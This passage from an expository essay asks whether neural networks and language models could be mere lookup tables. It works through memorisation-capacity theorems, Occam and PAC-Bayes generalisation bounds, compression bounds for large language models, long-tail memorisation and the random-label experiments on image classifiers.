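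### The shortest possible table

Harwood counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input and output and answers by searching for the input. The table doesn't have to hold the strings in full. A hundred inputs and a hundred outputs of a billion bits each would take 200 billion bits to write out, but the table could store a short codeword for each string and leave the translation to a separate program. Harwood doesn't count the translating and searching programs, so the result is a lower bound on the length of the whole system.

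Let N be the number of entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, so that a table for 100 inputs has N = 200. Suppose the i-th distinct codeword is lᵢ bits long and appears nᵢ times. The total length of the table is

L = Σ nᵢ lᵢ

The codewords can't all be short. For the program to know where one codeword ends and the next begins, their lengths must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality:

Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1

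This works like a budget. A 1-bit codeword uses half of it, a 2-bit codeword a quarter, and so on. The shortest table spends the whole budget and gives each codeword a share proportional to how often it appears, because otherwise moving some of the budget to a more deserving codeword would shorten the table. The shares add up to 1 and the counts add up to N, so 2^(−lᵢ) = nᵢ/N, which means that lᵢ = log₂(N/nᵢ). The minimum length is therefore

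L_min = Σ nᵢ log₂(N/nᵢ) = N × H

Here H is the entropy of the entries, with nᵢ/N as the probability of each codeword. Conant and Ashby used the same measure for outcomes.

Harwood's example is a program 10,000 bits long that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. A tester chooses inputs so that all the inputs and outputs are different. Each entry then appears once, H is log₂ N, and the table needs at least N log₂ N bits. That is 9,989 bits for 501 inputs (N = 1,002), which would fit in the program, but 10,011 bits for 502 inputs (N = 1,004), which would not. If the program gets all 502 answers right, it is therefore not a table of this type, though it may be computing some other function that agrees on the tested inputs.

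Repeated outputs make a table shorter, so a tester should choose inputs whose outputs vary. If only a few inputs matter, or if the world has no regularity to exploit, there may be no rule shorter than the table.

### Tables without keys

The bound assumes that the table stores its inputs, known as keys. A table does not need to store them if the inputs have a known order. For example, the table for the five-cell corridor could be a list of 20 actions, and the agent could work out that the action for cell 3 and goal 4 is the eleventh. The list still passes the row test, because one can point to the entry for any input. Its size in bits is only the number of inputs times the bits per output.

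The difference can be large. In the hundred-cell corridor, half of the 9,900 answers are "left" and half are "right", so an ordered list takes 9,900 bits. Harwood's formula gives about 161,000 bits for the same table with keys, because each key needs a codeword of about 14 bits. In the 10,000-bit example, N for an ordered list would count only the outputs, and ruling out such a list would take about 1,003 correct answers instead of 502. The 502 answers are enough only if the inputs are too irregular for a short program to number them.

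### Hashing, remainders and mixtures

Readers of the essay proposed several programs that are hard to classify as either a table or a rule. One reader asked about a table that divides the input by the number of rows and uses the remainder as the row number. In another version, the table first applies a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short number. Such a table gives an answer to every input, and many inputs share a row. Harwood had assumed that a table would return an error, or at least a wrong answer, for any input it didn't list.

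The reader suggested counting distinct outputs instead, since even a table with shared rows needs a row for each different answer. Harwood agreed that this is the limit for anyone who wants to exclude tables from every part of a program. The limit is weak for our two examples because the corridor has only two answers and addition modulo 113 has only 113. A program could therefore compute the sum and then use a 113-row table to look up how to print it.

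Some programs compute something simple and then use a table. Harwood considers the function (x mod 10)². For any positive whole number, a program can take the last digit and look up its square in a table with ten rows, so the program doesn't need to grow to handle more numbers. Like the corridor agent that looks up the difference between two cells, this program mixes computation with lookup and fails the row test.

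A program that can check an answer but not calculate one directly might also try every candidate until one passes, without using a table. The bound can show that a program is not a table, but not which algorithm it uses, and one reader argued that the specific algorithm almost always matters more for predicting behaviour. Harwood accepted that there are many finer distinctions but defended this one. If the possible inputs outnumber the rows of a finite table, the table will lack a correct answer for some of them, whereas a program that computes the function will still be right.

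### Modular addition and twenty-word prompts

The complete table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 cells. Each of the 113 answers is equally common, so storing one answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, and storing all the cells as an ordered list takes about 87,000 bits. If the table also stores the keys, Harwood's formula gives about 287,000 bits.

A small network can hold a table of nearly this size. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained networks to memorise a 96 by 96 table in which each cell held one of 96 answers, chosen at random. The table had the same form as one for addition modulo 96, but there was no rule to learn. The smallest network that answered every query correctly had about 34,000 parameters, calculated from the dimensions they report. Limited capacity is therefore no reason to think that a network of ordinary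 size has learned modular addition as a rule.

A language model reads its prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000²⁰ = 10^100 possible prompts of twenty tokens. Even if each answer took a single bit, a complete table would need 10^100 bits. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10^13 bits.

Such a network could store a next-token table covering every two-token prompt, but not one covering every three-token prompt. Naming one next token takes 16.6 bits, so the two-token table needs about 1.7 × 10^11 bits. The three-token table needs about 1.7 × 10^16 bits, roughly a thousand times what the network can store.

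The table would still be too large if it left out nonsense prompts, which arguably make up nearly all of the 10^100 and don't matter. Block supposed that only about 10^15 twenty-word sentences make sense, which is also the number of three-token prompts. A table covering only those single sentences would be about a thousand times too large.

### How many labels a network can store

So far we have counted the bits in a network's parameters as though the network could use all of them for storage. Theorists have studied whether it can since the 1960s. They usually ask how large a network must be to produce every possible assignment of labels to N inputs, including labels that follow no rule.

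*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) studies a network with a single unit. The unit multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive and "no" if it is negative. The weights define a flat boundary through the origin, and the output depends on which side of it the input lies. There are 2^N ways to label N inputs "yes" or "no", and C(N, d) is the number of these labellings that the unit can produce by changing its weights.

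Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation, named after the paper in which Cover later published the result. Take a labelling of N inputs that the unit can produce, and add one more input. If the boundary can pass exactly through the new point without changing the other labels, tilting it slightly one way or the other gives the new point either label. The old labelling then leads to two new ones. Otherwise it leads to only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so C(N, d − 1) of the old labellings lead to two. Therefore

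C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

Applying this repeatedly gives

C(N, d) = 2 Σ (N − 1 choose k), for k from 0 to d − 1

The formula requires the inputs to be in general position, here meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. With 2 weights and 4 inputs, it gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. The share is exactly one half whenever N = 2d, and for large d it falls sharply as N passes that point. A unit with 100 weights can produce almost every labelling of 150 inputs, half of the labellings of 200, and fewer than one in ten million of the labellings of 300. Cover therefore puts the unit's capacity at two random labels per weight.

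A unit that has fitted 200 random labels has memorised them, but it fails the row test because each answer depends on all 100 weights. A capacity limit therefore applies to memorisation in general, not just to tables with identifiable rows.

Eric Baum extended the analysis to networks with a hidden layer, a set of units between the input and the output. According to *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988), N/d hidden units, rounded up, can produce any yes-or-no labelling of N inputs in general position, where d is the number of values in each input. For 10,000 images of 100 pixels each, this means 100 hidden units with 100 weights each, or about one weight per image. *Capacity of Two-Layer Feedforward Neural Networks with Binary Weights* credits Cover and Baum together with showing that the capacity of a network with W weights and L hidden units lies between the order of W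 and the order of W ln L. The number of labels such a network can store therefore grows at most slightly faster than its number of weights.

### Fewer parameters, but not fewer bits

Deep networks, which have many layers, can use far fewer parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that about √N parameters are enough to memorise N labelled examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A million examples would then take thousands of parameters instead of a million. Earlier work showed that a network with W parameters can produce every labelling of at most about W² inputs, so no construction can do much better.

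Their network works in three stages:

1. It turns each input into a single number, with the numbers at least 2 apart.
2. It divides the numbers into about √N groups of about √N each. For each group, its weights contain two very long integers. One strings together the numbers that identify the inputs, and the other strings together their labels.
3. When an input arrives, the network selects the two integers for its group. It unpacks the stored numbers one at a time, compares each with the input's number, and outputs the matching label.

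This is a lookup table with keys, built from network parts. It passes the row test because one can point to the digits that belong to any given example.

The construction uses fewer parameters but not fewer bits, because about √N of its weights must hold about √N bits each, for a total of about N. Vardi and colleagues prove that the total can't be much smaller. A network with W parameters of B bits each can be described in about W(B + 2 log₂ W) bits, where the 2 log₂ W term is for recording which units each connection joins. There are therefore at most about 2^(W(B + 2 log₂ W)) such networks. N inputs have 2^N possible binary labellings, and each labelling needs a different network, so W(B + 2 log₂ W) must be at least about N. To memorise a million labels with a thousand parameters, a network would need roughly a thousand bits per parameter. If the connections are fixed and each parameter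 has 16 bits, memorising a million labels takes at least 62,500 parameters.

The saving also requires well-separated inputs and labels from a finite list. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that without separation, some sets of N inputs require at least (N − 1)/2 parameters. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) shows that memorising N labels from a finite list requires W²L² to be about N, where W is now the number of units in a layer and L is the number of layers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network 100 units wide and 10 layers deep could memorise a million examples with about 100,000 parameters (W²L), and one 10 units wide and 100 layers deep could do so with about 10,000. If the labels can be any real numbers in an interval, W²L itself must be about N, so extra depth no longer saves parameters.

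These proofs show that suitable weights exist. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training could get a network with far fewer than N parameters to memorise N examples.

### Transformers

Most large language models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens and use a step called self-attention to combine information from different positions. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) prove that about √N parameters are necessary and sufficient for a transformer to memorise one label for each of N well-separated sequences, and that this number hardly depends on the length of the sequences. Their transformer assigns each token a number, chosen so that different sequences have different averages, and uses self-attention only to compute those averages. It then finds the label with the method of Vardi and colleagues. The parameters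 again take up about N bits in total.

A language model has to predict a probability for every possible next token, so *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) argues for counting the distinct contexts in the training text rather than the documents, and for treating each output as a list with one number per vocabulary item. Kajitsuka and Sato report that the resulting bound for a one-layer transformer is proportional to the number of contexts times the size of the vocabulary. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves that for some sets of N sequences, a transformer needs about N parameters whether or not it writes out intermediate steps. The bounds differ because the papers make different assumptions about the inputs, the outputs and the task.

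Experiments by Basareh and colleagues seem at first to beat all of these bounds. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form "subject, relation, object" and searched for the smallest width at which a network could recall every fact. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, this width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, the attention and feed-forward layers had just 4,617 parameters.

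But each subject and object had its own token, and the network stored a separate list of numbers for each token. At the largest size, these lists held 99% of all parameters. Counting all parameters, the larger networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, so the number of parameters grew roughly in line with the information in the facts. With fewer token lists to hold the information, the network had to be wider. A width of 6 was enough for 9,216 facts about 9,216 entities. The 96-by-96 grid also had 9,216 facts but only 192 tokens, and it needed a width of 45, even though each answer carried fewer bits.

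Basareh and colleagues also tested facts with some structure. In one set, every relation was symmetric, as with siblings, so half of the facts followed from the other half. With 360 or more facts, the networks could be narrower than for random facts, but only when the researchers tuned the training thoroughly. These better-trained networks apparently combined memorisation with a rule, and they could be smaller to the extent that the rule replaced memorised facts.

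### What limited capacity excludes

A limit on capacity rules out a complete table when the domain is large enough, however the network encodes it, but still allows a partial table that lists some inputs and gives a default answer to the rest. A memory of 5,000 bits can't hold all 9,900 answers for the hundred-cell corridor, but it could hold the first 5,000 in a shuffled order that a short program can reproduce. An agent that used those answers and chose "right" everywhere else would be correct in about 75% of cases.

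Partial tables do even better when some situations are much more common than others. If a thousand situations make up 95% of an agent's encounters, and its default action is right in half of the rest, a table of a thousand rows gives it a success rate of 97.5%.

Like Shieber's judge, a tester can exclude such a table only by choosing questions unpredictably. Storing a million known twenty-token prompts in full, with one next token for each, takes about 350 million bits, the capacity of 22 million 16-bit parameters. If the tester draws evenly from all 10^100 possible prompts, the score will depend almost entirely on the default for prompts not in the table, and a default that scores well must itself be a rule of some kind.

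The necessity theorem of Richens and colleagues requires competence on every goal up to a given depth, so an agent with a partial table meets its premise only if the agent's default also works for every such goal the table doesn't list. Nayebi's theorem requires only low average regret, which a partial table can achieve if it covers the tasks that carry most of the weight in the average.

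## Why a table fails on cases it has not seen

Training data usually covers only some of the cases a network may later face, so a network that merely stored its training data would be a partial table.

### Guessing the missing sums

Suppose a table holds the right answers to 3,830 of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, the 30% on which Nanda and colleagues trained their network. For the other 8,939, a random guess or a fixed default is right about one time in 113. The table therefore gets about 99% of the unlisted sums wrong, and about 69% (0.7 × 112/113) of all sums.

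A table fails less often when there are few possible answers, as with the partial corridor table that was right in about 75% of cases. Including a small part of the true rule also reduces errors. If the table of sums looks up 50 + 40 whenever 40 + 50 is missing, it can answer about 51% of all cases correctly (1 − 0.7²).

If training covers all 12,769 sums, a table of the answers makes no errors, and no test on these sums can distinguish it from the rule. Near-complete coverage is realistic here, since about 59,000 random draws with replacement would leave only 1% of the sums unlisted. It is impossible in practice for the 10^100 possible prompts of twenty tokens.

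Nearest-neighbour methods are a harder case for the argument because they store every training example, as a table does, but still generalise. Given a new case, the method finds the most similar stored case and repeats its answer. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, as examples accumulate, the method's error rate settles at no more than twice the lowest rate any method could achieve.

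In the corridor, the most similar stored case is the one with the closest cell and goal numbers. With 30% of the cases stored, its answer is almost always right, because the goal nearly always lies on the same side in both cases. In the sums, each number is a separate symbol, so the obvious measure of similarity is how many symbols two sums share. The stored sums most similar to 40 + 50 are those with 40 in the first place or 50 in the second, such as 40 + 51, and none of them equals 90. The method therefore gets every sum it has not stored wrong, which is worse than guessing.

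A nearest-neighbour method is in effect a table with a rule for cases it has not stored, and it generalises through that rule. It stores its examples in the same way whether or not its measure of similarity suits the task, but how well it generalises depends on that measure.

### The Occam bound

The direct argument depends on what a table does with missing cases. A more general argument uses only the description length of a rule and the number of examples it fits. Its result is called the Occam bound, after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

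1. Choose a code for writing down rules before seeing any data. As with the codewords in Harwood's tables, the lengths must satisfy Σ 2^(−L) ≤ 1, where L is a rule's length in bits.
2. Take a rule that is wrong on a share ε of all cases. It answers m independently drawn examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. Allow each rule of L bits a probability of at most δ × 2^(−L) of fitting the examples by luck. Setting e^(−εm) equal to this limit gives ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. Any rule with a higher error rate is less likely than that to fit.
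4. Add these probabilities for all rules. Because the terms 2^(−L) sum to at most 1, the total is at most δ.

So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all m examples satisfies

error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the bound in this form. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson derives a simpler version in which all rules in a finite set count equally, and he sees it as the beginnings of a mathematical justification for Occam's razor.

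Now let m = 3,830 and δ = 0.05. A program for addition modulo 113 fits easily into 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, and the bound for a program of that length is (693 + 3)/3,830 ≈ 0.18. At 6.82 bits for each answer, the table takes about 26,100 bits, even without counting the bits needed to record which sums it lists. Its bound is about 4.7, which tells us nothing about its error rate because no error rate can exceed 1.

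(Nanda and colleagues drew their examples without repeats. This makes a bad rule even less likely to fit, so the bound still holds for the error rate over all 12,769 sums.)

More data doesn't help the table much. Each new entry adds at least 6.82 bits, so the table's error bound stays above ln 113 ≈ 4.7 as long as every example is new. With yes-or-no answers, the bound stays above ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is worse than the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss. The rule stays the same length as data is added, so its bound shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

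Mixtures of rule and table fall in between. Suppose the 1,000-bit rule comes with a list of 50 exceptions. Each takes 13.6 bits to identify the sum and 6.8 to store the answer, so the list roughly doubles the description and raises the bound from 0.18 to 0.37. If a rule gets some training examples wrong, a different version applies, which *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, derives in the same way:

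error ≤ training error + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

For a 1,000-bit rule and 3,830 examples, the added term is 0.30.

### Worlds without short rules

The bound does not guarantee that a short rule exists. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, in some worlds no learning method beats a table. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter give an exact version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). If every possible assignment of answers to inputs is equally likely, any method's expected error is (|Y| − 1)/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of possible answers.

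If the 12,769 cells of the addition table were filled with random numbers from 0 to 112, the cells in the training set would give no information about the others. Every method, including a lookup table, would then get 112/113 of the unseen cells wrong on average.

The Occam bound still holds when the answers are random, but it almost never applies to a short rule, because short rules almost never fit random answers. There are fewer than 2^1001 rules of up to 1,000 bits, and each fits 3,830 random answers with a probability of about 2^(−26,100), so the chance that any of them fits is below 2^(−25,000).

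However, treating all assignments as equally likely is a strong assumption. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and nearly all assignments have close to the maximum. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning when the data has low complexity. We can partly test whether real data has low complexity by looking for short descriptions that fit it, since this search would almost certainly fail if all assignments were equally likely.

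### What an empty bound leaves open

The bound of 4.7 is an upper limit on the error rate. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound allows any error rate, including zero, and doesn't show that the table of sums fails. Only the direct argument shows that.

A network that has learned modular addition perfectly might have a million bits of weights. If we describe it weight by weight, the bound on its error rate is about 181, although it never makes a mistake. If a researcher proves that the network computes the 1,000-bit rule, the bound falls to 0.18 without any change to the network. The bound therefore depends on the shortest description anyone has found. A table's error rate can also be far below its bound. A table filled by 59,000 random draws errs on about 1% of all sums, but its bound is about 1.0.

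Even an informative bound covers only new cases from the same source as the training data. Suppose the goal lies to the agent's right in every training case from the corridor. "Always go right" fits all of them and is shorter than the true rule. An agent that follows it will do well on more cases of the same kind, as the bound implies, but will fail whenever the goal is on its left.

Yang, Li and colleagues found this problem in language models trained on tasks made up of smaller subtasks. Some models were given the whole solution written so far, and others only the current subtask. With enough data, both kinds became accurate on problems like those in training. On longer solutions, accuracy collapsed for the models given the whole solution but not for the others. A model given the full text could, for instance, copy an earlier value that happened to equal the answer in training. Such a shortcut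 is neither a lookup table nor the intended rule, and the Occam bound can't rule it out.

### From single rules to regions of weights

Describing a network by its exact weights wastes bits, because small changes to many weights leave its answers the same. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this by describing a range of suitable weights. Before seeing the data, we choose a prior distribution P over weights. After training, we choose a second distribution Q and draw new weights from it for each prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q/P) over weights drawn from Q, replaces description length. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on weights that P made unlikely.

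With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every Q:

KL(ê‖e) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1)

Here ê is the average error on the training data and e is the average error on new cases. The left side treats them as the probabilities of heads for two coins. A looser form is easier to read:

e ≤ ê + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) )

Errors on new cases can't be much more frequent than errors in training if the divergence KL(Q‖P) between Q and the prior P is small relative to the number of training examples. If Q selects a single rule to which P gave a probability of 2^(−L), then KL(Q‖P) = L ln 2, as in the Occam bound. If instead one in every 2^1000 settings of a network's weights drawn from P performs the task, and Q covers all of these settings in proportion to their probability under P, the divergence is 1,000 ln 2, however many weights the network has.

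In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy used this approach to obtain what they believe were the first informative bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples. They trained networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters on 55,000 images to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then searched around each trained network for the broadest distribution Q that still gave few training errors.

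Their bounds on the error rate were between 16% and 22%. The randomised networks' actual test errors were about 3%, so the bounds were loose but well below the 50% expected from guessing. The smallest divergence, KL(Q‖P), was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, compared with the 55,000 bits needed to list the 55,000 yes-or-no labels. When the researchers trained a network of similar size on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats, or about 290,000 bits, and the bound guaranteed nothing about the error rate.

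These guarantees apply to networks with randomly perturbed weights, not to the original networks. But they show that networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters can fit real images using far less information than a list of the answers would take.

### Compressing language models

A related approach is to compress a network and count the bits in the compressed version. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied it to large image classifiers. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues extended it to models that predict the next token of a text.

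The network started from random weights that anyone could regenerate from a short seed. Training adjusted only a small set of numbers. Random matrices, which stayed fixed, expanded these numbers into changes to the network's weights. Describing the trained model took only the seed, a few settings and the small set of numbers, rounded and compressed.

They measured performance in bits per token, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and guessing evenly among all tokens scores 15.62. For a compressed model with the architecture of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), they proved an upper bound of 12.12. The upper bound on the share of wrong first guesses was 96.4%, compared with 99.99% for guessing evenly.

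The same network trained without this compression had an empty bound of 70.76, but it scored 4.35 bits per token on held-out text, much better than the compressed model's 10.53. The model with the worst guarantee performed best in the comparison, so an empty bound does not prove that a model will fail on unseen text.

The 2023 bounds counted each document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counted each token instead. This gave far more examples and allowed much longer descriptions. With its weights rounded to about 2 bits each, LLaMA2-7B, a publicly available model with 7 billion parameters, achieved a bound of 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for random guessing.

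They also compared GPT-2 with an actual table of how often each token followed a given short sequence. The bounds below are in bits per token.

| Previous tokens used | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Table of counts | 11.3 | 10.5 | 15.3 | 22.4 | – |

The table has the better bound when it uses at most one previous token. As the sequences get longer, it needs many more entries, and with four tokens its bound is worse than guessing. The network's bound keeps improving because its description doesn't grow in the same way. This comparison is between guarantees, not accuracy, but it shows that the network's guarantee doesn't come only from the kind of statistics a small table could hold.

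The bound covers only contexts that occurred in the training text. It limits the average error if we keep each context and draw a new next token. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this still requires generalisation, since text can usually continue in several ways and a stored copy has only one. But this guarantee is weaker than one for entirely new text.

To test what compression removes, the researchers in the same paper trained some models on number sequences generated by short programs and others on random sequences of the same integers, then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. The models trained on random sequences lost what they had learned much faster, as one would expect if stored facts take up more bits than patterns do.

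Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. In a typical case with 3 bits per parameter, they calculate that error on new tokens can exceed the training error by at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training error is about 2 nats, so the error on new tokens is at most about 3.8 nats, well below the roughly 11 nats that guessing would give.

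Their figures also allow a rough check on the table hypothesis. With three bits of storage and 20 training tokens per parameter, the model has 0.15 bits of storage for each training token. Text compressed to 2 nats per token still takes about 2.9 bits per token, so the weights could hold only about a twentieth of the training text. The rest of the model's success must come from something other than a stored copy.

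Finzi and colleagues also found that the guarantee improved as Pythia models got larger. They estimate from the training runs that the information in a model grows only as about the square root of its parameter count. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the models contain so little information.

### Do the bounds explain generalisation?

A compressed model may succeed for different reasons than the original. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier compression bounds for image classifiers, arguing that a bound which accepts many training errors in exchange for a short description may mostly measure the quality of the compression scheme. It also reports that the complexity term in one such bound hardly changed as the training set grew. The criticism is fairly strong against the 2023 language-model bounds too, because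 their compressed model was much worse than the original.

One response is to estimate description length from ordinary training. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) imagine a sender transmitting the training labels to a receiver who already has the inputs and the training procedure. The sender encodes each block of labels with a network trained on the earlier blocks, and the receiver trains the same network to decode it. The "regret" is the total number of bits sent minus the number the final network would have needed to encode the same labels. They prove that when the final network fits the labels almost perfectly, the average regret is an upper limit on a suitably defined description length of its weights.

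In a plain table of sums, earlier entries don't help predict new ones, so each answer takes 6.82 bits to encode and the regret for 3,830 examples is about 26,100 bits. A learner that found the rule after 1,000 examples would need about 6,800 bits for those and almost none afterwards. Yang, Shi and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between regret and generalisation error on two standard image datasets. This is good evidence that regret tracks something relevant, but it doesn't show that a short description causes generalisation.

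The bounds now extend to policies. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied language models that earn rewards when a program confirms their answers to mathematics, coding and other problems. They trained a large teacher model without restricting its description length, then trained a second model to imitate it using very few adjustable numbers. They counted only the bits of this final update. With 10,000 training problems and many sampled answers to each, a 100-bit update would lower the guaranteed success rate by about 6 percentage points, and a 1,000-bit update would lower it by about 19.

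The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% higher than the model's accuracy before this training, and within 6–11% of the compressed models' accuracy on the training problems. The updates are too short to hold a list of answers to those problems, so such a list can't be the main reason these models improved. But the calculation takes the original model as given, so it doesn't limit how much that model had already stored. The proof also covers only new problems from the same source.

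### Rare cases worth storing

Vitaly Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), however, that storing individual examples can be necessary for near-optimal accuracy when the data has a "long tail", meaning many types of case that are each rare but together common.

Suppose 1,000 rare types each make up one in 10,000 cases, for a total of 10%, and knowing the label of one type does not help predict the others. Among 10,000 training examples, about 368 of these types appear exactly once. A learner that does not store examples it has seen only once has to guess the labels of these types. If the labels are yes or no, it gets half of them wrong, which adds 368 × 1/10,000 × 1/2, or about 1.8 percentage points, to its error rate on new cases.

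Feldman's theorem generalises this calculation. The error above the optimum is at least the expected number of one-off training examples the learner gets wrong, multiplied by the expected frequency of a type that has appeared once. The learner can't store only the useful examples because, as *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023) explains, a mislabelled example and the only example of a rare type look the same during training, although only the second helps later. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) describes tasks where a near-optimal learner must retain even irrelevant details of its examples.

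Under the definition used so far, memorising an example brings no gain on unseen cases. In Feldman's sense, a learner memorises an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the example but would be unlikely to do so without it. This definition allows a memorised label to help with other cases. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), removing a rare group from the training data sharply reduces accuracy on the test cases that depend on the group and leaves accuracy on the rest unchanged.

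A plain lookup table works only when exactly the same input returns. If the training data contains one photograph of a rare bird, the next photograph of that species will differ in almost every pixel, so a table keyed on whole images will have no row for it. To recognise the same kind of bird, the learner needs a suitable measure of similarity, as a nearest-neighbour method does.

The theorem weakens the link between short descriptions and accuracy. Each of the 368 labels takes about 11 bits to store, 10 to identify the type and 1 for the answer. Storing them all adds 0.28 to the Occam bound but lowers the true error rate by 0.018. A capable network trained on such data may therefore store many individual answers alongside its rules, so finding some of these answers would not show that the whole network is a table.

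## Experiments with random labels

A lookup table can hold any set of answers, including answers that follow no rule. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether ordinary training can make a neural network do the same. They trained standard image-recognition networks on labels chosen at random.

### Fitting labels that follow no rule

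Most of the experiments used CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which apply the same filters across the whole image, and plain networks with one or three hidden layers. Each had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues corrupted the data in several ways:

- Partially corrupted labels: with probability p, an image gets a random class instead of its own.
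- Random labels: every image gets a random class.
- Shuffled pixels: the same random rearrangement of pixels applies to every image.
- Random pixels: each image has its own random rearrangement.
- Gaussian noise: random pixels with the same mean and variance as the real images replace every image.

The random labels stayed fixed during training, so the same image-label pairs recurred throughout. The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks trained without weight decay or data augmentation. Random guessing would be 10 per cent accurate.

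| Network | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

With the same settings, training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. When only some labels were corrupted, they still fitted every training example, but the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the proportion of corrupted labels increased. They were therefore learning the remaining pattern and memorising the exceptions.

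On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. It scored 0.11% on the test images, about the same as guessing.

The small Inception network had enough capacity to memorise the random labels. A random choice among ten classes takes 3.3 bits to store, so the 50,000 CIFAR10 labels take about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per parameter.

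### Switching regularisers on and off

Regularisers are changes to training that discourage a network from fitting accidental details. Zhang and colleagues tested weight decay, dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) and data augmentation (which trains the network on altered copies of the images, such as cropped or flipped ones).

With true labels on CIFAR10, Inception reached 89.05% test accuracy with random cropping and weight decay, 86.03% with weight decay alone and 85.75% with neither. Regularisers mattered more on ImageNet, where test accuracy was 77.84% with data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, 72.95% with augmentation alone and 59.80% with none of them. Even 59.80% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

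Regularisers also did not prevent memorisation in most cases. With weight decay at its default strength, Inception and the network with three hidden layers still fitted all the random labels on CIFAR10, and the network with one hidden layer fitted 99.21%. AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, Inception fitted 91.18% of the random labels with both dropout and weight decay.

### What the experiment refuted

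These results refute the idea that standard networks generalise because they can't memorise. Inception could store every label, and training could find the weights to do it, yet the same network trained on true labels got about 86% of new images right.

The same reasoning undermines a class of theoretical guarantees. Rademacher complexity, a traditional measure, measures how well the functions a network can compute fit random yes-or-no labels. If they fit perfectly, the measure takes its maximum value and the resulting bound rules nothing out. More generally, a guarantee that depends only on the network and the training method must give the same figure for true and random labels. Because it has to allow for the gap of 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy on random labels, it cannot explain the gap of 14 points on true labels. Guarantees based on the trained weights, such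 as Dziugaite and Roy's, avoid this problem.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a model can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new cases. They used a kernel method, which is related to the nearest-neighbour method but classifies an image by adding up its weighted similarities to all the training images. It fitted every training label for handwritten digits and misclassified only 1.2% of new digits.

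Their paper set off a search for better explanations, but *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found none of them satisfactory.

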